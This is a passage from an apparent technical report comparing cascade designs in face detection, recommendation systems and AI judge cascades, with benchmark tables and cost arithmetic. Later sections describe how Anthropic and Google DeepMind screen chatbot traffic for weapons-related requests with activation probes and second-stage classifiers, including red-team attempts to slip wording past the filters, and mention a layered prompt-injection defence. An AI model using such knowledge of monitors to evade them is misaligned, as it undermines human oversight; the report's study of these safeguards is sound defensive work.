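| Final adjustment | 3.6 | 85.1% |

The share of faces found rises after each adjustment, even though the cascade never brings back a rejected window. If a surviving window overlapped a face too little to count, the adjustment can move it onto the face, which then counts as found.

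With stricter thresholds, only about 0.3 percent of windows reached the last network, and a 640-by-480-pixel image took 71 milliseconds on one processor core. Scanning the whole image with the last network took 770 milliseconds. But the test looked only for faces about 80 pixels across. *Multi-Branch Fully Convolutional Network for Face Detection* (2017) points out that CascadeCNN slows down quickly when looking for smaller faces. By the formula in the 2015 paper, the scan starts with 352 windows for 80-pixel faces and 6,580 for 20-pixel faces.

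MTCNN, the best-known neural cascade, followed a year later in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *Joint Face Detection and Alignment using Multi-task Cascaded Convolutional Networks* (2016). It used three networks that also learn to locate the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. Zhang and colleagues trained the second and third networks on the output of the earlier ones, much as Viola and Jones had done. In their tests, 300 runs of the first network took 0.031 seconds and 300 runs of the last took 1.347, 43 times as long. For CascadeCNN's networks, the ratio was 94.

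### One pass over the whole image

Two 48-pixel windows four pixels apart share 92 percent of their pixels. A detector that cuts them out and runs a network on each repeats most of the computation. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so it can instead run once over the whole image, and overlapping windows can reuse the results where they overlap.

*FaceBoxes* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a fast detector built this way. Its first few layers shrink the image 32-fold in each direction, which keeps the later layers fast. The network then scores a regular grid of preset boxes, called anchors, in five sizes from 32 to 512 pixels, and predicts how far each box should move to fit a face. A 640-by-480 image gives 8,525 boxes. The program drops those that score below 0.05, keeps the best 400 and merges the overlapping ones. It still rejects nearly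 every box, but only after the whole network has run.

Anchors also reduce the work of finding faces of different sizes. A cascade that scans a pyramid of shrunken copies of an image can't reuse results from one copy to the next. In an example from *Anchor Cascade for Efficient Face Detection* (2018), each copy is 79 percent as wide as the one before, so it has 63 percent as many pixels. Four copies together have 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 = 2.28 times as many pixels as the largest. A detector with four anchor sizes can find the same faces from the smallest copy alone, which has 0.25 times as many pixels as the largest. That is about a ninth of the work, which the paper rounds to a tenth.

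The FaceBoxes paper compares several detectors on FDDB. Accuracy is the share of faces found at 1,000 false positives, and speed is measured on 640-by-480 images with an ordinary processor.

| Detector | Design | Faces found | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACF | Hand-built features | 85.2% | 20 |
| CascadeCNN | Cascade of networks | 85.7% | 14 |
| MTCNN | Cascade of networks | 94.4% | 16 |
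| FaceBoxes | Single pass | 96.0% | 20 |

The processors differed, so small differences in speed mean little. CascadeCNN's row also combines two settings, because its 14 images per second come from the stricter thresholds and the search for 80-pixel faces. Accuracy improved much more from CascadeCNN to MTCNN than from MTCNN to FaceBoxes, so most of the gain here came while the detectors were still cascades.

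FDDB soon became too easy. Feng, Yu and colleagues judged in *Detect Faces Efficiently* (2021) that detectors could find almost every face in it. WIDER FACE separates the designs better. It has 393,703 faces, half of them only 10 to 50 pixels high. The next table gives average precision, which summarises how many faces a detector finds and how many of its detections are really faces, across all thresholds. The figures for MTCNN and HR are calculated from differences that Feng and colleagues report.

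| Detector | Year | Design | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 2016 | Cascade of three networks | 84.8% | 60.8% |
| CMS-RCNN | 2017 | Two stages | 89.9% | 62.4% |
| HR | 2017 | Single pass, large | – | 82.3% |
| FaceBoxes | 2017 | Single pass, small | 85.9% | 55.7% |
| RetinaFace | 2020 | Single pass, large | 96.7% | 91.4% |
| WeaveFace | 2026 | Single pass, small | – | 87.1% |

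A single pass didn't guarantee better accuracy, since FaceBoxes did worse than MTCNN on the hard set. The big gain in accuracy came from HR, which used a much larger network and combined fine detail with the surroundings of each face. A cascade that crops small windows early has little of that context.

### Why the single pass won

The best-documented reason is predictable speed. Zhang and colleagues, in the FaceBoxes paper, and Feng and colleagues both criticize cascades for slowing down as the number of faces grows. This hardly mattered when Viola and Jones's detector ran on ordinary photographs, but a neural cascade's last network is far slower than its first. At the speeds measured for MTCNN, each window passed through the second and third networks adds about 6 milliseconds. A hundred faces with one window each would add 0.6 seconds if processed one at a time. A single network takes the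 same time however many faces there are, apart from merging the boxes at the end.

Another complaint, made in the FaceBoxes paper, is that optimising each network in a cascade separately complicates training and makes the final detector worse than it could be. Search engineers had the same trouble with separately trained stages, although the evidence that joint training helps in search was mixed. Feng and colleagues add that single-pass face detectors could quickly borrow improvements from the much larger field of general object detection.

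FaceBoxes still trains on the non-faces that are hardest to classify, as cascades did, and keeps at most three of them for every face. Viola and Jones needed a chain of stages to collect such examples, but a single network can select them during training by ranking examples by error.

Graphics processors clearly helped make large networks practical, but it is harder to establish whether they also put cascades at a disadvantage. These chips work best when thousands of calculations follow the same steps, and a cascade gives each window a different amount of work. This plausibly favoured a single pass, but the early measurements don't show it. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics card made two cascades, CascadeCNN and MTCNN, about 7 times and 6 times as fast respectively. It made FaceBoxes, a single-pass detector, about 6 times as fast, even though FaceBoxes ran on a newer card.

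Learned features explain the gain in accuracy better than they explain the move away from cascades, since CascadeCNN and MTCNN were cascades that used learned features too. The move came when one network could learn to handle easy and hard backgrounds together, so dividing the problem into simpler parts, which Li and colleagues had listed as an advantage, no longer helped much.

### What small devices use now

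By 2021, small single-pass detectors ran well even on phones and cheap cameras, where a cascade might still seem necessary. Feng and colleagues describe one that processed 105 images per second at 320 by 240 pixels on a 1.5 GHz ARM processor, a type common in phones and small computers. Its accuracy was modest, with 39.5 percent average precision on WIDER FACE's hard set.

WeaveFace, described in Kim and Jung's *Weave Mamba Fusion* (2026), shows how small such detectors have become. It has 0.34 million parameters, about a ninetieth of RetinaFace's 29.5 million, and needs 1.16 billion operations for one pass over a 640-by-480 image. However, its 87.1 percent on the hard set comes from running the network on several resized copies of each image and combining the results, which takes more computation than a single pass. Feng and colleagues had warned about this practice, which was already common.

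Specialised chips also suit single networks. According to *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026), some single-pass detectors for general objects process more than 100 images per second on an Edge TPU, a small neural network accelerator, but models with more complicated connections slow down considerably.

*Facial Expression Recognition System Using DNN Accelerator with Multi-threading on FPGA* (2025) directly compares a Viola–Jones-type cascade with a single neural network on 205 difficult photographs. The cascade reached an average precision of 0.531 and took 798 milliseconds per image, while the network reached 0.917 in 42 milliseconds. The accuracy gap is convincing, but the speed gap isn't a fair measure of the two designs. The cascade ran on an ordinary processor, while the network ran on a special accelerator and received images reduced to 640 by 480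 pixels. The cascade had about six times as many pixels to search, based on the average image size that Feng and colleagues give for this photo set.

Boosted cascades are still used, however. OpenCV still includes them, *Introduction to Computer Vision* still covers them in 2026, and Cook and colleagues found one in a traveller kiosk. They need no accelerator and users don't have to train them, which probably matters more to the people who choose them than a difference of a few milliseconds. It is unclear how many small devices still rely on them.

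### One model for recommendations

Recommendation systems choose items for users who haven't typed a query. Like search engines, most of them retrieve candidates and then rank them. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing both steps with one model at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, and reports a 1.6 percent increase in watch time.

OneRec reads a user's history and generates the codes of videos the user would probably like, instead of scoring videos one by one. The program then looks up the matching videos. Each code has three parts, which run from a broad category to finer distinctions. Each part has 8,192 possible values, so there are about 550 billion codes, far more than the number of videos. Choosing the first part still rules out every video whose code starts differently, so something like early rejection continues inside the model. A search that keeps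 several partial codes open reduces the risk of rejecting a good video early.

The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) puts OneRec's operating cost at 10.6 percent of the old pipeline's. More than half of the old system's resources went to communication and storage, and its main ranking model used 11.2 percent of the graphics processors' capacity, compared with 28.8 percent for OneRec. If communication and storage took exactly half of the resources and OneRec eliminated both, doing the remaining computation at the higher rate would cut the cost to about 19 percent of the old pipeline's. The two changes therefore explain much of the saving, though perhaps not all of it. Unlike in face detection, measurements support the argument about graphics processors here.

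How much OneRec improves quality depends on what it is compared with. The table shows results from Kuaishou's main app. In the version with selection, a separate reward model chooses among the videos OneRec generates.

| Measure | OneRec alone, against old system | With selection, against old system | With selection, against old system without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.01% | +0.54% | +0.20% |
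| Watch time | +0.07% | +1.98% | +0.75% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% | +0.88% |
| Follows | −2.88% | +3.24% | +1.29% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% | +3.18% |

Without the selection step, the single model only matched the old system on time spent in the app, and it lost some likes, follows and comments. The best version therefore still generates candidates and then picks from them, as a two-stage system does. The comparison also favored OneRec, because it replaced the part of the traffic where the old system showed leftover results from earlier requests at busy times. Against a version of the old system that computed fresh results for everyone, the gain in time was less than half as large, and likes on the platform's second app fell by 1.71 percent. Still, matching a pipeline that engineers had refined for years, at about a tenth of the operating cost, is a strong result.

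A single model can also fail in ways that a pipeline doesn't. After reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on scores for its own output, more than half of the codes OneRec generated matched no video. An extra reward for valid codes raised the valid share to 95 percent. OneRec also promoted more recycled clips from content farms unless engineers filtered its output or changed its rewards.

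OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main feeds in 2025, and all of them in its local services business, according to the technical report. *OneMall* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to shopping, in a system that serves more than 400 million users a day. *GR-LLMs* (2025), a survey, makes the general argument that using one model keeps errors from passing between stages and avoids training stages for conflicting goals. But most of the large-scale evidence comes from one company reporting on its own products.

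Web search seems to have changed less. The most detailed public account of Google's ranking, the 2023 court testimony, describes a staged system, and research papers from 2026 still treat retrieval followed by re-ranking as the normal design. Neither source shows exactly what a large engine runs today, but there are good reasons to expect search to change more slowly. A recommender can usually find a good substitute for a missed video, but some searches are for one particular page. A search engine also has to find pages that appeared minutes ago, and a model that generates codes for pages may not yet have learned when to produce the codes for new ones.

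### When a cascade stops paying

The break-even rule from the beginning assumed that running the costly test on everything means paying its full price every time. Sharing work breaks that assumption. Let *s* be the average cost per item of running the costly test on everything together, as a fraction of its cost for one item alone. As before, the cheap test costs *c*₁, the costly test costs *c*₂ and a share *p* of items reaches the second stage. If the scattered items that reach it can't share work, the cascade saves money only when

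*c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂ < *s* × *c*₂

or, dividing by *c*₂, when *c*₁ / *c*₂ < *s* − *p*. If *s* is smaller than *p*, the cascade loses even with a free first stage.

Suppose a cheap test costs one cent per item and passes 20 percent of items on to the full test, and sharing would reduce the cost of the full test to 30 percent of what it is without sharing. The table shows the cost of testing a thousand items as the full test gets cheaper.

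| Price of costly test | All items, no sharing | All items, shared work | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $1,000 | $300 | $210 |
| $0.10 | $100 | $30 | $30 |
| $0.01 | $10 | $3 | $12 |

Without sharing, a tenfold fall in price reduces the cascade's saving from 79 to 70 percent, or from $790 to $70, while the work of building, tuning and auditing the extra stage stays the same. With sharing, the same fall in price eliminates the saving. After a second tenfold fall, the cascade loses money with or without sharing.

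CascadeCNN's measurements fit this pattern. If its last network had become ten times as fast, scanning the whole image with it would have taken 77 milliseconds instead of 770, only slightly more than the cascade's original 71. The cascade would have sped up too, but only in the part that used that network. Two years later, FaceBoxes took about 51 milliseconds, on a somewhat faster processor and for a much wider range of face sizes.

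A cascade still saves computation when re-ranking web pages. A language model that reads the query together with each page has to repeat most of its work for the next page, so *s* is close to 1. If an engine re-ranks 50 of 1,000 candidates, *p* is 0.05, and the cascade saves computation as long as the earlier stage needs less than about 95 percent of the language model's computation per page. BM25 needs a tiny fraction of the language model's computation, and that fraction would still be small if the model needed a hundred times less computation.

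## Where does a cascade of AI judges match these systems, and where does it differ?

A language model that judges answers has to read each one separately, much like a re-ranker reading web pages. Sharing work therefore saves little, and a cascade can still pay. It usually runs like this:

1. The cheap judge reads the item and the rubric, and returns a verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. If the confidence is at or above a threshold, the verdict stands and nobody reviews it.
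3. Otherwise, the fallback judge evaluates the item, and its verdict replaces the first one.
4. If the fallback judge has a threshold too and falls short of it, the item goes to another judge or a person, or gets no verdict.

Designers handle the last two steps differently. When Li and colleagues tested JEV, GPT-6 judged the escalated items without seeing JEV's verdicts, and its verdict was final regardless of its confidence. Seeing JEV's verdicts would have given GPT-6 more information but made its mistakes depend on JEV's.

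*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) presents a cascade of AI judges with a statistical guarantee of agreement with people. The cascade started with a small model, Mistral-7B, and escalated to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. Even GPT-4 had a confidence threshold, so the cascade could end without a verdict. With a target of 85 percent agreement on pairs of chatbot answers, it decided 63 percent of the pairs.

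### Where the confidence comes from

The obvious measure of confidence is the probability that the model gives to its own verdict. Jung and colleagues found that this probability badly overstates how often people will agree with the verdict. On AlpacaEval, a set of instruction-following tasks, Mistral-7B agreed with people on 62 percent of pairs, and its confidence was almost always close to 100 percent, off by an average of 37 percentage points. A randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 46 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, so no threshold on this confidence can separate good verdicts from bad.

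To address this, they simulate several human annotators. They show the model five examples of one person's choices and ask it to predict that person's choice on the new pair. They repeat this for five people and average the probabilities, so confidence is low when the simulated people disagree. This reduced Mistral-7B's average error in confidence from 37 points to 7.5 and raised the 46 percent to 63. Even GPT-4 reached only 72 percent on the same measure, so many wrong verdicts still come with more confidence than many right ones.

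### Setting a threshold that promises agreement

Suppose a developer wants accepted verdicts to agree with people at least 90 percent of the time. The developer runs the judge on 500 pairs that people have already labelled, then tests thresholds from the strictest down.

| Threshold | Verdicts accepted | Disagreements with people | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 7.8% |
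| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 24 | 8% | 10.4% |

The upper limit is the highest true disagreement rate that would still produce as few disagreements as observed at least one time in ten. At 0.85, the observed rate is an acceptable 8 percent, but the true rate could be above 10 percent. The developer therefore stops and uses 0.90, which settles 40 percent of the pairs. The developer can't use a looser threshold, even if it would pass, because trying many thresholds and keeping any that passed would raise the chance of accepting one by luck.

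The procedure guarantees that, for at least nine in ten sets of labelled pairs, the verdicts it accepts on new pairs from the same source will agree with people at least 90 percent of the time.

The margin for chance makes a large difference. Jung and colleagues repeated their experiment on summaries of Reddit posts with 1,000 random splits of the data and a target of 90 percent. When they set GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate alone, GPT-4 met the target in only 47.5 percent of the splits. The full method with three judges met the target in 90.8 percent and settled almost as many pairs.

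In a cascade of AI judges, the developer sets each judge's threshold using only the labelled items that earlier judges passed on, just as Viola and Jones measured each stage on the windows that reached it. The one-in-ten risk has to cover all the judges, so each gets a share of it. If each judge's accepted verdicts meet the target, all the accepted verdicts together do too, because the overall disagreement rate is an average of the judges' rates. In a face detector, by contrast, the stages' detection rates multiply, so each extra stage can only lower the overall detection rate. Adding a third judge doesn't weaken the guarantee in this way, although few labelled items may be left for setting its threshold.

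The guarantee also covers only average agreement across the accepted items. A judge that agrees with people on 95 percent of chat answers and 70 percent of maths answers still reaches 90 percent overall if four-fifths of the accepted items are chat. The guarantee requires new items to resemble the labelled ones, too. When Jung and colleagues labelled answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from others, the method still met its targets in more than 90 percent of splits. This was a fairly mild change, since the users' questions came from the same service.

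*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out that the method assumes disagreement falls as confidence rises, which isn't always true. Where the assumption is false, the step-by-step search should mostly stop too early and settle fewer items, because it never skips past a threshold that fails.

The assumption gets weaker when a judge has to pick the best of many answers instead of two, because its probability is spread over all of them. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that confidence predicts agreement less well as the number of answers grows. Using labelled examples, they first check where the judge ranks people's favourite answer. If it is in the top three about 90 percent of the time, the judge's top three become the shortlist for every new question. They then set a threshold, much as in the example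 above, on the gap between the judge's choice and the runner-up in the shortlist.

The cascade works more like a search engine than a face detector, because its shortlist is a candidate set with a cutoff chosen for 90 percent recall. The success rates multiply again, so if each step allows 10 percent error, the guarantee is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent agreement. This guarantee assumes that a confident choice is no more likely than other choices to come from a shortlist that left out people's favourite. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested that assumption but couldn't prove it.

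With ten answers per question, the two-step method reportedly met its target in more than 90 percent of random splits, while a single threshold did so in fewer than 80 percent. But the reported figures can't all be right. With a single threshold, the strongest judge is said to have averaged 85 percent agreement on the summaries, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, yet fallen short of 81 percent in almost a quarter of the splits. A spread that narrow can't produce so many failures. The two-step method may well be better, but it is hard to tell by how much.

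### What corresponds to what

| | Face detector | Search engine | Judge cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Window | Document | Model output, or a pair of outputs |
| Stage | Classifier with a few features | Ranking function | Judge |
| Early exit | Rejection below a threshold | Removal below a cutoff | Accepted verdict above a threshold |
| What goes on to the next stage | Possible faces | Top-scoring documents | Items the judge is unsure about |
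| Hidden error | Missed face | Relevant document lost from the candidate set | Wrong verdict that nobody reviews |
| Second chance | Other windows on the same face | Similar documents | Usually none |

The least obvious match, in the third row, is between a rejected window and an accepted verdict. In both cases the item leaves the cascade, so no later stage can correct a mistake. The match is only partial, as the fourth row shows, because a window that clearly contains a face must pass through every stage of the detector, while an answer that is clearly right leaves a judge cascade at once.

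### Both kinds of error can become final early

Most judge cascades have a two-sided exit, meaning the cheap judge can either pass or fail an answer without escalating it. If it is confident but mistaken, it can pass a wrong answer or fail a right one, and the fallback judge never reviews the decision. Adding a judge at the end can therefore correct mistakes only on items that earlier judges escalated, whereas adding a stage at the end of a face detector can reduce the detector's false alarms.

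The designer can instead raise the first threshold, or set a separate one for each verdict. If passing a wrong answer does more harm than failing a right one, the cascade could require a confidence of 0.99 to pass an answer and only 0.90 to fail it.

Some judge cascades have a one-sided exit. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on making language models refuse selected kinds of request, uses one to count refusals. A small classifier checks each response, and any refusal it detects is final. Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, judges the rest using a strict rubric. The cascade can therefore never count fewer refusals than the larger model would alone. It may count more, for example if the small classifier labels a response a refusal because it starts with an apology, even though it goes on to answer the question.

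*HydroJEV* (2026), which cites Viola and Jones, describes a one-sided screen for cyberattacks and faults in water networks. JEV's verdict is final only if it classifies an event as harmless, meaning a normal fluctuation or a faulty sensor. The paper justifies this rule by saying that the worst error is to dismiss a real attack or fault, but a harmless verdict can make that very error final. Another version of the cascade fits this reasoning better because it accepts a harmless verdict only when a rule-based check agrees, and sends everything else to a language model.

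### When positives are common

Wu, Rehg and Mullin, in *Learning a Rare Event Detection Cascade by Direct Feature Selection*, call face detection "a canonical example of a rare event detection problem". The savings from a one-sided cascade depend heavily on that rarity. Suppose a cheap test costs 1 per item and a costly one costs 100. The cheap test never misses a positive, but it passes 10 percent of negatives. If *b* is the base rate, the average cost per item is

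1 + 100 × (*b* + 0.1 × (1 − *b*)) = 11 + 90 × *b*

| Base rate | Items sent to the costly test | Cost per item | Positives among the items sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 11.1 | 1% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 11.9 | 9% |
| 10% | 19% | 20 | 53% |
| 50% | 55% | 56 | 91% |
| 90% | 91% | 92 | 99% |

Running the costly test on every item would cost 100 per item, so the cascade saves 89 percent at the lowest base rate in the table and 44 percent when half of the items are positive. A better cheap test would hardly help in the second case, because half of the items would still go on to the costly test even with no false positives, and the cost per item would fall only from 56 to 51.

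Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing which class to call positive. If only 2 percent of a model's answers are wrong, they can screen for wrong answers instead of right ones. This doesn't work for pairwise comparisons, because each position wins about half the time when the two answers appear in random order, so neither verdict is rare.

With a two-sided exit, the cost per item does not depend directly on the base rate. At the same prices, it would be 31 if the cheap judge were unsure about 30 percent of items. The one-sided cascade would then be cheaper only if fewer than about 22 percent of items were positive.

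Xu and colleagues (2014), in *Classifier Cascades and Trees for Minimizing Feature Evaluation Cost*, proposed a more general design, a tree in which inputs take different paths and each path computes different features. A judging system could similarly send maths answers to one judge and chat answers to another, so that an easily recognised maths problem doesn't have to go through a judge that is bad at maths first.

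The table's last column affects how a developer should measure the costly test. When half of all items are positive, a test that always answered "yes" would be right on 91 percent of the items it receives. The costly test's accuracy on escalated items therefore means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always answering "yes".

*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) develops this point for a layered defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. A common way to measure a stage is to remove it and see how much worse the system gets. The paper argues that how large this effect can be depends on how many inputs reach the stage, how many of those are malicious, and what the system does when the stage gives no verdict. None of these depends on how well the stage classifies. Replacing the stage with one that always gives the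 same verdict is more informative than removing it.

### One verdict for each item

A face detector that wrongly rejects one window can still find the face in an overlapping one, and a search engine that drops a good page can often return another. A model's answer normally gets only one verdict from the first judge, and it has no similar backup if that verdict is wrong.

For pairwise comparisons, a judge can evaluate the two answers a second time in the opposite order. Li and colleagues did this with JEV and averaged the results. If JEV gives answer A a probability of 0.96 when A comes first and 0.70 when it comes second, the average is 0.83, so a cascade with a threshold of 0.9 escalates the pair.

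Reversing the order of the two answers mostly catches cases that JEV was already unsure about. The reversal changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, and its original confidence was 0.9 or higher on only 3 of those. Swapping the answers does little when the judge has misunderstood what they say, just as shifting the detection window does little to help a face detector find a face whose eyes are covered.

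How much a wrong verdict matters depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. In an average score over a thousand answers, seven wrong passes and seven wrong fails cancel out. But if all fourteen errors favour elaborately written answers, a weakness Li and colleagues found in JEV, they would raise the score of any model that writes that way. If each verdict decides whether to block somebody's request, errors in opposite directions don't cancel out.

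### The last judge is not the truth

People rarely disagree about whether a photograph contains a face, though they sometimes draw loose boxes around faces. They disagree much more about which of two answers is better, especially on pairs that a judge cascade leaves unsettled. Jung and colleagues had three to five people label each of 600 pairs of chatbot answers. On pairs that the cascade settled, an average of 90 percent of the labels matched the majority choice, compared with 82 percent on pairs it left unsettled. A single human reviewer at the end of the cascade would therefore differ from the majority on nearly one in five of the pairs they review. Using several reviewers would make the results more consistent, but some of these pairs may have no clear winner.

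A language model used as the final judge in a cascade has a different weakness. According to *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), language-model judges' assessments often differ systematically from people's, so their errors don't average out over many items. If the final judge favours a certain style, escalating more items to it lets that preference affect more of the results.

The target used to set a threshold also matters. Jung and colleagues set theirs to reach a chosen level of agreement with people. Li and colleagues set JEV's so that the cascade would lose at most two percentage points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone. This rule keeps the cascade's accuracy close to that of GPT-6, its fallback judge, but doesn't improve GPT-6's own judgments.

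Even the labels may be wrong. A member of Li and colleagues' team reviewed 26 items from HaluEval, a set of answers labelled as supported or unsupported by evidence. Both JEV and GPT-6 had disagreed with the label on all 26, but the evidence contradicted or failed to support the label in 24 of them. A developer who uses such labels to set a threshold will count good verdicts as errors and escalate more than necessary.

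The judges in a cascade are also less likely to correct one another's mistakes than the stages of a face detector are. Viola and Jones trained later stages on the mistakes of earlier ones, but developers usually buy their judges ready-made, so nobody has trained the fallback judge on the cheap judge's mistakes. Both may have been trained on much of the same text, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes the judges it compares as "wrong in the same places". When both make the same mistake, escalation produces the same wrong verdict at a higher price, and anyone who compares the two verdicts will take their agreement as confirmation.

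### The closest match to face detection

Screening a chatbot's traffic for dangerous requests resembles face detection much more than grading answers does. Such requests are very rare, the system must check everything, and most of the traffic is easy to clear. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic screens for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

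In an early version, a small language model read every exchange between a user and the chatbot and flagged about 10 percent. A model about three times as large then examined the flagged exchanges, and the system refused only those that the larger model also flagged. Because a flag from the first model led to a second check instead of a refusal, Cunningham and colleagues could set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks. Viola and Jones similarly let their first stage pass half of the non-faces so that it would miss few faces.

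The first stage, however, used too much compute. If it takes 1 unit per exchange, and the second stage takes 3 units but runs on only a tenth of exchanges, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that, matching the reported share.

Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the first stage with a probe that reads activations the chatbot has already computed. In their example, a probe uses about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a separate model with four billion parameters uses about 8 billion. The probe adds so little computation that nearly all of the remaining total comes from the second stage. In a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of real traffic. The average computation, in the same units as before, is then 0.055 × 3 = 0.165, about an eighth of the earlier 1.3. Their paper also reports roughly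 an eightfold reduction. The full system flagged 0.05 percent of the traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

The exit is one-sided, since the probe can clear an exchange but can't refuse one by itself. Unlike most grading cascades, the system also keeps a running score and checks the chatbot's response repeatedly as the text appears. The running score works much like a soft cascade, because the final decision gives the probe's score a weight of 0.55 and the second model's 0.45. The repeated checks work a little like overlapping windows on the same face, and they let the system flag a harmful exchange that looked innocent at first.

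Cunningham and colleagues also found that the mistakes of the probe and the second model are more independent than those of two separate language models, even though they had trained all of them on the same kind of data. Grading cascades could probably benefit from this, because two judges that work differently can complement each other better than a small and a large version of the same model.

An important difference from face detection is that attackers look for wording that gets past a filter. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had people try to break the system, rather than testing it on a fixed set of examples, as one would test a face detector on photographs. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the testers found one serious weakness, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the version without a probe. These counts are too small to show which version is safer.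 They also don't measure how many harmful exchanges the probe clears in ordinary use, because those exchanges never reach the second model.

Google DeepMind's system for Gemini also starts with a probe, but it is a less exact match because its probe can flag a request without a second check. Kramár and colleagues therefore had to worry much more about the probe's false alarms. When choosing thresholds, they weighted an error on ordinary harmless traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, whereas Viola and Jones's asymmetric training gave more weight to misses. Attacks are so rare that even a low false positive rate would produce far more false alarms than detected attacks. In Anthropic's design, a second model examines the probe's alarms before the system refuses anything.

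## Do cascades of AI judges save money without losing accuracy?

When a cascade escalates an item, it returns the fallback judge's verdict, so on those items it is exactly as accurate as the fallback judge working alone. Only the items that the cheap judge keeps can make a difference. If it keeps a share *k* of all items, then

cascade accuracy − fallback accuracy = *k* × (cheap judge's accuracy on kept items − fallback judge's accuracy on the same items)

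*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) proves an equivalent formula that holds if the fallback judge gives the same verdict whether or not a cheap judge comes before it.

Suppose a cheap judge keeps 700 of 1,000 answers and escalates the rest to a fallback judge. The cheap judge is right about 665 of the 700, and the fallback judge would have been right about 658. The cheap judge is therefore one percentage point more accurate on 70% of the answers, which makes the cascade 0.7 points more accurate overall than the fallback judge alone. The other 300 answers don't affect the comparison because the fallback judge decides them either way. The cheap judge could be wrong about all of them, so a judge with mediocre overall accuracy can still make a good first stage.

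Li and colleagues' results for JEV and GPT-6 fit the formula. On 4,850 benchmark items, JEV had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 3,744, or 77 percent. JEV judged 94.7 percent of those items correctly and GPT-6 judged 94.4 percent correctly, so the formula predicts that the cascade will be 0.2 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone. The measured accuracies were 90.2 percent for the cascade and 90.0 percent for GPT-6. Spending the same money on escalating random items would have given 89.0 percent, so using JEV's confidence to choose them added 1.2 points.

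### GPT-6's accuracy at a lower price

Li and colleagues worked out those figures after seeing the results. For a fairer test, they chose a threshold of 0.9 using 96 pairs of answers and applied it unchanged to 1,610 other pairs. Most of these came from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and the rest from JudgeBench, a harder set in which the judge must pick the objectively correct answer.

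They then ran the whole procedure live on two new sets, choosing a new threshold for each. One, PPE, pairs a right and a wrong answer by the same model to questions in maths, science, coding and similar subjects. The other is a second part of JudgeBench, with answers by a different model.

| Test pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
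| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| Both together (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| New: PPE (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| New: JudgeBench, second part (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| Both new sets (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

On the first 1,610 pairs, the cascade judged 15 more correctly than GPT-6, a lead of 0.9 percentage points, at 41 percent of the fee. Among the pairs JEV kept, it judged 17 more correctly than GPT-6 on RewardBench and 2 fewer on JudgeBench.

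The cascade's lead over GPT-6 may come partly from bad labels. A member of the team, who couldn't see the labels or the verdicts, reviewed disputed pairs from a sample of 400 RewardBench pairs. Where JEV and GPT-6 disagreed, the reviewer sided with GPT-6 in 17 cases and with JEV in 5, which put GPT-6 3 points ahead on the sample. The review included pairs that the cascade would have escalated, so it doesn't show how many of the 17 extra pairs JEV got right. Still, it is safer to say that the cascade matched GPT-6 than that it beat it.

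The cascade escalated 31 percent of the pairs to GPT-6 but cost 41 percent as much as using GPT-6 on every pair. JEV's fee is too small to explain the gap. The reported figures imply that GPT-6 costs nearly three times as much on a JudgeBench pair as on a RewardBench pair, and JudgeBench pairs were also far more likely to be escalated. A cascade tends to avoid the stronger judge's fee mostly on pairs where that fee is low.

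On the new sets, JEV alone was 14 points behind GPT-6. The procedure therefore set stricter thresholds, 0.95 and 0.99, and the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly while saving a quarter of its fee. But the cascade kept JEV's verdict on only about 147 of the 570 pairs, and on only 18 of the 170 in the second set. GPT-6 judged the rest, so the cascade's accuracy could hardly differ from GPT-6's. Still, the procedure handled a weak first stage as it should, by letting the cost rise and keeping the accuracy the same.

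The cascade saved much time only where it escalated fewer pairs. In a live rerun on 510 of the earlier pairs, the median wait was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for GPT-6 alone. On the new sets, the median was 1.87 seconds, compared with 1.91 seconds for GPT-6 alone.

### Choosing a threshold from about 100 labels

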